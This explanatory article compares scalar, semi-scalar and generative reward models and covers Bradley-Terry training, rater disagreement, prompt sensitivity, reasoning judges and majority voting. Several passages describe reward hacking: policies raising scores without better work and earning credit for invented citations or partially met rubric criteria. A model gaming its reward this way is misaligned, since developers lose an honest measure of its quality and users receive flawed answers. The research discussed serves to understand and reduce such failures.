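# Scalar and generative reward models: what each can and cannot take into account when scoring language model outputs

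## What reward models do and how an evaluation can be incomplete

A reward model scores the outputs of a language model. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses to a prompt and to train the language model to produce responses that score well. The language model being scored is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next action. For a language model, the action is the next piece of text.

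A training run needs a great many judgements of a model's outputs, and human judgements are expensive. For some tasks, a short program can compare the answer to a sum with the known answer, or run a piece of code against tests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls such checks rule-based rewards and notes where they become hard to design. A proof can be correct in many ways, and a mathematical answer has many equivalent forms. In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a checker that may reject "180 minutes" because the answer key has "3 hours". No short program can judge whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. Reward models fill this gap by estimating quality, but their estimates can also be wrong. Wang observes that rule-based checkers tend to reject right answers, while reward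 models can err by accepting wrong ones.

### Two uses for a score

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy does not change.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this sort, takes the average reward of several responses to one prompt as its baseline, as Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, explains. In its simplest form, the signal for response *i* is

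r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x)

where x is the prompt, yᵢ the response, r its reward and r̄ the mean reward of the group. Suppose four responses score 2, 5, 5 and 8. The mean is 5, so training pushes the policy towards the last response, away from the first, and hardly at all in respect of the middle two. If one of those two 5s is a lucid explanation and the other a muddle, the policy learns nothing from the difference. A quality that leaves the score unchanged exerts no pull on training. In best-of-N such an omission costs a poor choice now and then, whereas reinforcement learning can turn it into a habit of the policy.

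Most reward models learn from preference data, in which each item consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. HelpSteer3, the dataset used to train the reward models in *RRC* (2026), contains 40,500 labelled examples, along with written human feedback on the responses. Labels can also come from sources other than people. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses about 420,000 pairs, some labelled by the language model GPT-4o and others by a rule-based checker that separated correct answers from incorrect ones. A label alone shows which response won but not why, so a reward model trained only on labels must infer the reasons from patterns across many pairs, and it may infer the wrong ones.

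In pointwise scoring, the reward model gives a score to a single response. In pairwise scoring, it takes two responses and decides which is better. Pairwise decisions are often easier, at least for people, but they provide less information because they don't show whether either response is good. Pairwise scoring also does not apply directly to a single response, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a drawback in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*.

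### Scalar, semi-scalar and generative reward models

The most important difference between reward models here is what they output, which Liu, Wang and colleagues use to sort them into three types.

A scalar reward model maps a prompt and a response to one number in a single pass. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a small component, called a head, that outputs the number. They often train it with the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's.

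A generative reward model keeps the ability to write, so it gives its judgement in words, and a program extracts the score from the text. Many such models write a chain of thought, which works through the problem in intermediate steps, before giving an answer. The part of the output that states the decision is called the verdict. Some generative reward models are trained specifically to evaluate. Others, called judges, are general language models that a developer has only prompted to evaluate.

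Semi-scalar reward models combine the scalar and generative approaches by writing a critique and then producing the score with a numeric head. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), for instance, a critique head first writes an assessment of the response, and a scoring head then computes the reward from the query, the response and the critique.

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and a policy replies, "Up to two weeks in a sealed container." The three types might produce the following outputs (the figures are invented, and scales differ between models).

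| Type | Output for the same response |
|---|---|
| Scalar | −2.1 |
| Semi-scalar | "Clear and direct, but two weeks is far too long for cooked rice." Then, from the numeric head: −2.6 |
| Generative | "The user wants a safe storage time. Two weeks is far too long, and following this advice could make someone ill. Score: 2 out of 10." |

All three outputs are unfavourable. The scalar output does not show whether the storage time or something else, such as the brevity of the reply, lowered the score.

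Papers use the names for reward models inconsistently. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call scalar models "discriminative", and so does *RRC*. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, however, "discriminative" describes pairwise comparison, whatever form the output takes. "Outcome reward model" usually means a model that scores a whole response instead of its separate steps. A generative model can do this too, but *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, lists outcome reward models and generative reward models as alternatives. Liu, Xu and colleagues also treat the semi-scalar design as a special case of the generative type. Wu notes that "verifier" and "evaluator" can both mean a reward model. Readers comparing papers therefore have to check each model's inputs and outputs instead of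 relying on its label.

### From a judgement to a reward

A generative reward model's written judgement must be converted into a number or a ranking before it can be used to train a policy. This is fairly simple with pointwise scoring. Liu, Wang and colleagues have the model write a critique that includes a score for each response, by default a whole number from 1 to 10, and extract the scores from the text. Other methods use the probability the model assigns to a word such as "Yes", or combine several judgements by voting.

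Pairwise verdicts such as "Response 1 is better" must be converted before they can serve as rewards. For reinforcement learning, *Reward Reasoning Model* compares every pair of responses and turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. For best-of-N, where only the winner matters, a knockout tournament is enough. With eight responses, comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, while a knockout takes seven. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (NVIDIA, 2026) combines scoring with pairwise comparison. Its generative reward model reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. The training procedure compares all pairs of responses to a prompt this way and aggregates the scores.

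In each of these procedures, the reward is the only part of the evaluation used to train the policy. An insightful observation in the critique does not affect training unless it changes the score or the ranking.

Generative reward models have only recently become common in large training runs. In June 2025 Wang described conventional scalar models as the only class fast enough for common use in reinforcement learning, because a model that writes a critique before every score is very slow. Developers have since used generative models in several prominent cases despite their slowness. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a language model with 235 billion parameters as a generative reward model. Citing earlier papers, NVIDIA said it did so because such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without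 doing better work. *GLM-5* combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, on the view that generative models are harder to exploit than outcome models but vary more from one judgement to the next.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. It replaced them with a generative reward model and training data built around rubrics, which are lists of criteria for checking a response. The policy also serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. One worry is that a policy that lacks knowledge of a fact will not detect errors about it when judging its own responses.

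### Three ways to miss something

An evaluation is incomplete when its score does not reflect something that bears on the quality of the response. Liu, Xu and colleagues define a reward model as a function that takes a problem, a response and optional context, such as a reference answer or an external knowledge base, and typically outputs a single number. Relevant information can be missing from the input, lost between input and output, or outside what the output is meant to measure.

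Suppose a cooking app has a note that a user is allergic to nuts. The user asks for a quick pasta sauce, and the policy suggests a classic pesto, which contains pine nuts. The evaluator receives the request and the recipe but not the note, and gives a high score. The score is reasonable given that input, which would be identical for a user without the allergy. Longer reasoning could at most raise the possibility that someone might have an allergy.

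Missing information can also do harm when the criteria look strict. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes medical criteria that demand evidence the judge cannot verify, so a response with invented citations earns credit. The paper proposes naming the expected sources in the criteria or letting the judge look them up, and rewarding responses for reporting that evidence is absent.

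In other cases the information is in the input but has no effect on the score. Suppose a user asks for an email to a landlord in under 100 words, the policy writes 250, and the evaluator scores the email as if the request had no limit. One can test for this by deleting the limit from the request and scoring the same email again. If the score doesn't change, the limit had no effect on it. The test requires a response that breaks the limit, since an 80-word email should get the same score either way. A written critique isn't enough to show that the limit affected the score, because it can mention the 250 words without the score changing.

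*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes subtler cases, in which the verifier, the model that checks responses against the rubric, overlooks a requirement that the rubric states explicitly. When a criterion requires two things at once, the verifier may accept a response that satisfies only one. When a criterion asks for at least three distinct items, each with an explanation, the verifier may give full credit to a response that merely mentions several.

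Finally, an evaluation can be incomplete even when the evaluator takes account of everything it was asked about, because the criteria or the final number can still leave something out. For example, the criteria for a camping packing list might require a tent, a sleeping bag and a stove. A response that includes all three gets full marks even if it recommends running the stove inside the closed tent for warmth, which can kill through carbon monoxide poisoning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes presence-based criteria, which reward content for appearing, from absence-based ones, which penalise errors or unwanted content. Adding absence-based criteria only partly helps, because, as *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* points out, they cover only the errors their writer anticipated.

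Such omissions can also penalise a good response. The same paper reports a clinical question where the right management is disputed. All the scoring criteria restated one side, and an answer that used the diagnostic criteria to argue for the other side received no credit.

A score can leave out something that the criteria cover. Suppose the camping list has to meet ten equally weighted criteria instead of three, and one of them rules out dangerous advice. The response with the stove in the tent fails that criterion but meets the other nine, so it scores 0.9. A duller but safe list that meets eight scores 0.8, so the dangerous response ranks higher even though the evaluator marked it down for the danger.

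The main question is which of these failures depend on the type of reward model. Suppose a scalar model gives a recipe with pine nuts the same score whether or not the user is allergic to them. There are three possible causes. The model may not have been given the user's profile, in which case a generative model without the profile would have done no better. It may have been given the profile but trained on preference data that contained no profiles, so it never learned to use one. Or a single pass that produces a single number may be too little computation to connect pine nuts with an allergy mentioned a page earlier. Only the third cause is a limit of scalar models as a type. The first two come from what the model was shown and how it was trained, so replacing it with a generative model may not fix them.

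## How a scalar reward model computes its score

A scalar reward model takes the prompt and the response as one continuous text, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the network processes the whole sequence once. For each token, the network computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, then refines it layer by layer using information from that token and the ones before it. The model computes the score from the last token's hidden state, because only that hidden state can reflect the entire prompt and response.

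The head, which takes the place of next-word prediction, multiplies this last hidden state by a list of learned weights and adds up the products:

r(x, y) = w · h

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the last hidden state and w the weights. If h were (2, −1, 0.5) and w were (0.4, 0.3, −0.6), the score would be 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The head is a single linear layer with far fewer parameters than the network beneath it. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models of this design by adjusting every parameter of the network as well as the head. Such training can change which features of a response reach the last hidden state.

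### Learning from pairs of responses

Preference labels give the model no scores to copy. The Bradley-Terry model links labels to scores by treating the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as a function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The training loss for one labelled pair is

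−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the score difference is almost three times as large. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal score as a weighted sum of qualities such as accuracy, coherence and politeness, with weights that depend on the prompt. The training labels don't include these qualities or their weights. If most of the chosen responses in a dataset are detailed, the model can therefore reduce its loss by rewarding detail everywhere, even on prompts where a short answer would be better. Wang and colleagues conclude that scalar reward models suit surface qualities that matter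 for nearly every prompt. They expect a model scoring the correctness of a mathematical answer to fall back on proxies, such as how detailed the solution is. Their argument is theoretical, and it combines the limits of the labels with the limits of scoring in a single pass. Labels that gave reasons would help only with the limits of the labels.

### Comparing scores across prompts

The loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt would not change it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) state in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that preferences determine the scores only up to a constant shift. A model could therefore score every response to one question near 5 and every response to another near −5, whatever their quality, and still fit the data perfectly.

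A shift shared by all the responses to a prompt is harmless for many purposes. Best-of-N compares responses to a single prompt, so the shift cannot change which one scores highest. The simple form of GRPO subtracts the average reward for the prompt, which removes the shift. The shift matters when a developer pools responses to many prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% as training data or to accept everything above a fixed threshold, because it can move all the responses to a prompt in or out of the selection.

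To measure how much this matters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored all 1,512 responses with six released reward models and kept each model's top 30%. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. So the scores carried some information across prompts.

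To remove the shifts, the researchers then generated twelve extra responses for each prompt, averaged their scores and subtracted that average from the scores of the original four. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, yet the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on pairs, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not reward these shifts. This is probably because a network that has learned what good responses look like applies the same features to every prompt, which makes its scores somewhat comparable across prompts even though training does not require it. The average rating also fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points for two Claude models acting as judges, so useful differences between prompts are not unique to scalar models.

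Scores are more comparable across prompts when a developer trains for comparability than when it emerges by accident. In a matched experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on the same HelpSteer2 responses. One group learned to predict each response's rating directly, and another used the Bradley-Terry loss. The two groups ranked responses within a prompt about equally well (68.1% and 66.8% accuracy), but the first group's selections averaged 3.22 and the second's 3.04. Both groups had the same scalar design, so the gap comes from the training objective. It is less clear whether such gains carry over to a policy. In a preliminary test, policies trained on data filtered with and without the shifts performed about equally well.

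### What happens when raters disagree

Labels from different people usually go into one dataset without any record of who gave them. Suppose a user asks what inflation is, and the policy offers a brief answer, A, and a long one with examples, B. Of the raters, 60% know some economics and prefer A with probability 0.6. The other 40% are new to the subject and prefer A with probability only 0.05. The pooled probability is

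0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38

The Bradley-Terry model fits this data with r_A − r_B ≈ −0.49, a modest preference for B. Trained on the first group alone, it would give +0.41, and on the second group alone, −2.94. The pooled score therefore ranks B above A even though the majority prefers A, and it understates how strongly the minority prefers B.

The pooled difference of −0.49 also differs from the average of the two groups' differences, which is −0.93. This gap widens as the minority's preference grows stronger. If the newcomers preferred A with probability 0.001 instead of 0.05, their difference would grow from −2.94 to −6.91, but the pooled difference would only move to −0.57, because a vote for B counts once whether the rater finds A slightly worse or useless.

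*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training combines preferences across hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each candidate by its average success against the others. Suppose 60 raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40 rank them in the order B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each response to each of the others.

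| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

B receives the highest score because every rater prefers it to C, even though 60% of them prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would score higher than B, so the order of two responses can depend on which other responses the raters compared them with. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can fit any scores. Real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, so the exact Borda ranking is an idealisation.

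Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For a poorer student, the same information could determine whether they can afford college. On average, mentioning the grant does more good than harm, but most comparisons go against it, so the model learns to score it lower. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. In the inflation example, a population in which everyone preferred A with probability 0.38 would produce the same labels as the two groups, even though the average benefit would be different. However, if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned order matches the average.

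They tested the effect on a dataset in which raters had labelled half the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which criterion the raters had used. The researchers then gave the model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful output, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher than the safe one. The harmful response scored higher for 52.4% of the prompts with a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% with one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 25.1% with one trained on both. But the model trained only on the harmlessness labels was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

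Raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that several people had labelled and found divided preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs. Raters mostly differed over matters such as length, format or an ambiguous request, and outright errors explained a minority of cases. The paper also tested whether a narrow gap between two scores could identify the divided pairs. Ordinary scalar models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, even when they were trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's. Their score gaps were similar for divided pairs and for pairs on which raters agreed.

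A generative reward model trained on the same pooled labels has the same problem. If training rewards it whenever its verdict matches the label, it does best by always answering "B" for the two explanations of inflation, because "B" matches 62% of the labels and "A" only 38%. Its written judgement might mention that some readers would prefer A, but the reward does not depend on whether it does. Zhang and colleagues report related evidence from a judge that they prompted but did not train on these labels. In one dataset, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators were divided and 73.1% of those on which they agreed, although it could have declared a tie. In the other dataset, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

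A scalar model can represent disagreement among raters if its head outputs more than one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a distribution of scores for each response. They then compared responses by the low end of the distribution, which penalises a response that some raters would dislike strongly. With this method, the harmful response won for 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues' distributional models scored 0.58 to 0.65 at identifying pairs of responses that divided raters. Such a model can show that raters are likely to disagree, but it cannot identify which side the current user is on unless the input includes information about that user.

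### Whether the score depends on the prompt

The prompt is always in the input, but it may not affect the score. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They had policies write several solutions to each problem and scored every solution with the full input. They then rescored the solutions after deleting the question, swapping it for another one or changing its numbers, and in other runs after cutting parts of the solution.

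For a Skywork reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, deleting the question changed the scores least. Of the three alterations to the question, changing its numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Of the cuts, removing all the working and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect.

The researchers also used the altered scores for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across four mathematics benchmarks, with 16 solutions per question for the Skywork models and eight for the Llama models.

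| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

When scoring solutions without the question, the smaller Skywork model still achieved about four-fifths of its improvement over no selection. The Llama outcome model kept about 70% of its improvement, which was much larger to begin with. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and do not really check it against the problem.

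The results for swapped and altered questions indicate that both Llama models use the question to some extent. If they ignored it, their scores would be the same whatever question they received, but with the wrong question they selected worse answers than no selection at all. Deleting the question probably does little damage because a worked solution usually repeats the figures from the problem, so a reader can often check the arithmetic without seeing the question. Changing the question's numbers does more damage because they then contradict the solution. Without the question, the model can't catch a sound solution to the wrong problem, but in best-of-N most candidates at least attempt the right one.

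The four models don't all produce their scores in the same way. The Skywork models appear to use a numeric head, since Skywork tags its 7B model for text classification. RLHFlow's Llama models appear to use the probability of a particular token, since Xu and colleagues cite them as an implementation of a generative process reward model. Deleting the question did limited damage to the performance of both families, so the numeric head is unlikely to be the reason the damage was limited. The Llama models depended more on the question, but they also had different training data and scored solutions from a much weaker policy, so this difference can't be attributed to token probabilities. All four models learned from correctness labels, not human preferences.

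Poolwise tests whether scores depend on the correct prompt in ordinary conversation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt and under four prompts drawn at random from the rest of the dataset. In the six main scalar reward models, the response's own prompt gave the highest score for 88% to 99% of responses, where chance would give 20%. When they replaced the response with a fixed, generic reply as a control, the result dropped to chance. The high percentages therefore came from the match between prompt and response, not from prompts that raise the score of any reply. On a second dataset, the same six models again reached 88% to 99%, and three generative judges did no better, at 86% to 96%.

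Detecting that a recipe does not answer a question about tax is easy, however, and a model that can do so may still miss a word limit buried in the prompt. When the researchers used prompts on related subjects that asked for something else, scores dropped clearly less than with random prompts for five of the six models, and about the same amount for the sixth. In a further test, they deleted the conversation before the user's last message. This shifted the scores of all seventeen models they tested by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, so text from much earlier in the input does affect the score.

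### What a single pass rules out

A scalar model can take any kind of text as input, so a developer can add criteria, a user profile or a source document, up to the maximum input length. Pitis and colleagues found that existing preference models benefit from added context, though they sometimes underweight it. In the inflation example, a scalar model whose input stated the reader's background could learn to give both scores, +0.41 and −2.94, depending on that background.

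A scalar reward model cannot write down an intermediate result and then use it, however it is trained. Every input passes through the same number of layers, so the longest chain of dependent steps is the same for a one-line sum as for a ten-page proof. A longer text gives the network more positions to work on in parallel but no extra layers. To check a calculation with many steps, the network must complete the check within those layers or rely on features of the text that usually accompany a correct answer.

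A scalar reward model gives the same score each time it runs on the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses on a different type of processor at higher numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. For the Claude judges, by contrast, they sampled ten ratings per response and averaged them. A developer who wants a range of scores for the same input from scalar models has to train several.

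Finally, a scalar model outputs no explanation of its score. Its head can output several numbers, and three of the six models in Poolwise have separate outputs for attributes such as helpfulness. These numbers can show that a response is weak on one attribute, but not which sentence is at fault or what is wrong with it.

These limits come from scoring without writing out any reasoning, so they also apply to generative judges used that way. For its three open generative judges, Poolwise computed each rating from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 as the next token. These judges wrote no reasoning first, so they had no more opportunity to work through a problem than a scalar model of the same size.

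### Scores part-way through a response

A scalar model normally produces one score, at the end of the response. The architecture allows a score at every token, because the head can turn any token's hidden state into a number. But standard training uses only the last position, and the numbers at earlier positions are close to noise.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured this by comparing pairs of responses using the scores half-way through each. Standard scalar models of various sizes picked the better response 48% to 60% of the time from these scores, and 84% to 94% of the time from their final scores. Nikulkov then added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One penalises the gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other penalises jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. Both terms treat the later score as a fixed target, so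 training moves the early scores towards the final one and leaves the final one free to fit the labels.

With a model of 32 billion parameters, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while final accuracy stayed at about 93.5%. Some small models improved much less, including one with 1.7 billion parameters that went from 52.3% to 57.6%. The architecture and the preference data were unchanged, so the original failure was a result of training.

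Intermediate scores can help locate an error. Nikulkov scored a response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers that had 10 in place of 8. The new model's score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as the later ones turned out right. However, an intermediate score is a forecast of the final score and depends on how responses in the training data usually continue, so a weak opening can score well if responses that begin that way tend to end well.

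On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, a version trained on mathematics scored 44.9 out of 100, slightly better than the other models trained only on final outcomes. A much larger model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. Even when the score drops at the right place, a person or another model has to work out what the mistake was.

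## How a generative reward model reaches a verdict

Unlike a scalar model, a generative reward model can write down intermediate results and use them to produce its score, but it doesn't have to. The four main variants differ in how much text comes before the score and in how the score is taken from the output. In the table, x is the prompt, y the response and h the last hidden state.

| Variant | Text written before the score | Score |
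|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | P("Yes" given x, y) |
| Reasoning, then verdict | Chain of thought t | P("Yes" given x, y, t), or the verdict itself |
| Critique, then numeric head | Critique c | w · h(x, y, c) |
| Self-written criteria | Criteria and critique | Grade stated in the text |

### The probability of one token

In the simplest variant, the input is the prompt, the response and a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score is the probability of "Yes". A response at 0.9 therefore ranks above one at 0.6, although the model would most likely write "Yes" for both. In pairwise scoring, where the model chooses between responses A and B, the score is the probability of "A".

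This is close to what a scalar model does. To get a token's probability, the network multiplies the last hidden state by that token's weights and compares the result with those for all other tokens. If only "Yes" and "No" are possible, this simplifies to

P("Yes") = σ((w_Yes − w_No) · h)

This is a linear head followed by the logistic function, except that the weights start from pretrained values instead of arbitrary ones, which may help training.

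In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) introduced a way of training reward models to predict the word "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. They also trained the model to imitate correct solutions, which improved its verification unless the training mix included too many of these solutions. As a baseline, they trained a scalar classifier on correct and incorrect solutions.

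The tests covered two word puzzles and school mathematics. One puzzle was to give the last letters of several words, and the other was to sort a list of words. The researchers trained the reward models on lists of two to four words and tested them on lists of five or six. For the mathematics, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions, and smaller Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters scored them for best-of-N selection. Without reasoning, the token-probability models did about as well as the scalar classifiers or slightly better, as one would expect from the formula.

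### Reasoning before the verdict

In the second variant, the model first writes a chain of thought and then answers the same question. The score is still the probability of "Yes", but it now also depends on the chain of thought.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a problem about a man who replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and two other services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution being scored treated $10 as the price of the pair rather than of each service, so it calculated a discounted price of $8 instead of $16 and concluded that he saves $42. The scalar classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning model calculated the price of the pair and identified the discrepancy. Its average score over 32 chains of thought was 0.0015.

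The researchers trained this variant on examples of reasoning. A program generated the examples for the word puzzles. For the mathematics, Gemini generated them with a correct solution to compare against, and the researchers kept those that reached the right verdict. The trained model had no correct solution to compare against when scoring.

On school mathematics, selecting with the reasoning model raised the share of solved problems from 73% without selection to 93.4%. This comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, so the next table also includes the scalar classifier. It gives the percentage of problems solved, and both reward models were trained only on school mathematics.

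| Test | No selection | Scalar | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The scalar model provides most of the improvement on every test, and reasoning adds more on the harder ones.

*Reward Reasoning Model* isolates the effect of reasoning more cleanly by comparing two 32-billion-parameter generative models that started from the same model and trained on the same data. One gives its verdict directly, and the other reasons first. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, the reasoning model scored 98.3% in the math and code category, against 90.9% for the direct model. But it scored lower on hard chat questions, 81.1% against 85.1%, and led by only 0.8 points overall. Reasoning seems to help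 most when choosing the winner requires working something out, and it can hurt when the choice depends on a general impression.

### A critique followed by a numeric head

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul et al., 2024) used the semi-scalar design, in which the numeric head reads a written critique as well as the prompt and response. The model trains on preference pairs with a critique of each response. It learns to write critiques by imitating those examples and to score responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. Because critiques vary from one run to the next, a developer can sample several and average the scores. Compared with classic scalar models, the design raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points at 70 billion.

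### Criteria written for the case at hand

A generative reward model can write an accurate critique that overlooks what matters most. For example, it might praise the layout of a medical answer without checking whether the answer is true. Some of these models therefore write criteria for the particular prompt before they assess the response. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe explicit criteria as a recent trend in generative reward modelling.

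DeepSeek-GRM, built by Liu, Wang and colleagues, receives a prompt and any number of responses. Its instructions list general criteria, such as usefulness and relevance, and tell it to add criteria specific to the prompt, with weights. It then writes an analysis and grades each response. The model writes the final grades itself, without a program to apply the weights, so a grade may not equal the weighted sum that the criteria imply.

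Removing the criteria step lowered DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy across four benchmarks from 69.9% to 67.5%. But writing criteria doesn't always improve accuracy. When GPT-4o wrote its own criteria without special training, its accuracy on hard chat questions barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. With criteria from DeepSeek-GRM, it rose to 78.1%.

The reward model in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classifies the request as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and compares the two responses with its own solution. For a chat task, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and then compares the responses.

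The RM-R1 paper gives the example of a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A version of the model trained only by reinforcement learning gave relevance 40% of the weight, split the rest between comprehensiveness and clarity, and chose the response with the longer list. The full RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight, at 40%, and chose the other response. Both versions had the same architecture and input, so the first version left out accuracy because of how it was trained.

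### Learning to reach the right verdict

One of the two main ways to train these models is imitation. The model learns to reproduce finished judgements, which may be a bare "Yes" or pages of reasoning. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues had stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, explain why the preferred response in each pair was better. They then trained RM-R1 on about 8,700 of these explanations.

When trained with reinforcement learning, the reward model is the policy. It writes a judgement of a labelled pair and receives +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. RM-R1 samples seven judgements per pair and trains with GRPO, so a pair has no effect on training if all seven verdicts are the same. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses the same rewards but has no example judgements to imitate. It starts from models that had already learned to reason at length.

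On RewardBench, reinforcement learning alone raised the score of a model with 32 billion parameters from 85.8% to 89.5%. Adding instructions to write criteria and classify the task raised it to 90.8%, and adding imitation training before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4%. Chen and colleagues argue that imitation alone encourages shortcuts. The examples the model imitates are selected for quality, so they rarely include cases where a shortcut fails. In reinforcement learning, the model judges new pairs itself, encounters those cases and loses reward when it gets them wrong.

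When trained to give only the answer, RM-R1's starting model averaged 77.4% across three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for RM-R1. A third version, trained to imitate the stronger models' explanations and then to answer directly, reached 77.8%, so access to those explanations accounts for little of the gap. The rest comes from reasoning at scoring time, reinforcement learning, or both, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

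### Repeated judgements and voting

Because a generative reward model's judgements vary between runs, a developer can sample several and combine them. Suppose that five judgements of a pair are independent and that each is right with probability 0.7. The majority is right if at least three are, which has the probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Independence is a strong assumption, because all five judgements come from the same model and the same input. If the input lacks the note about the user's nut allergy, as in the pesto example, all five will probably approve the recipe. Their agreement will then look like confidence, although it only shows that they were based on the same information.

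The results in *Reward Reasoning Model* show that a model's repeated judgements can be far from independent. On response pairs from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, the larger model was right 80.5% of the time with one judgement and 81.3% with a majority vote of five. If the five judgements had been independent, the majority would have been right about 95% of the time. The model must therefore make most of its errors on the same pairs each time.

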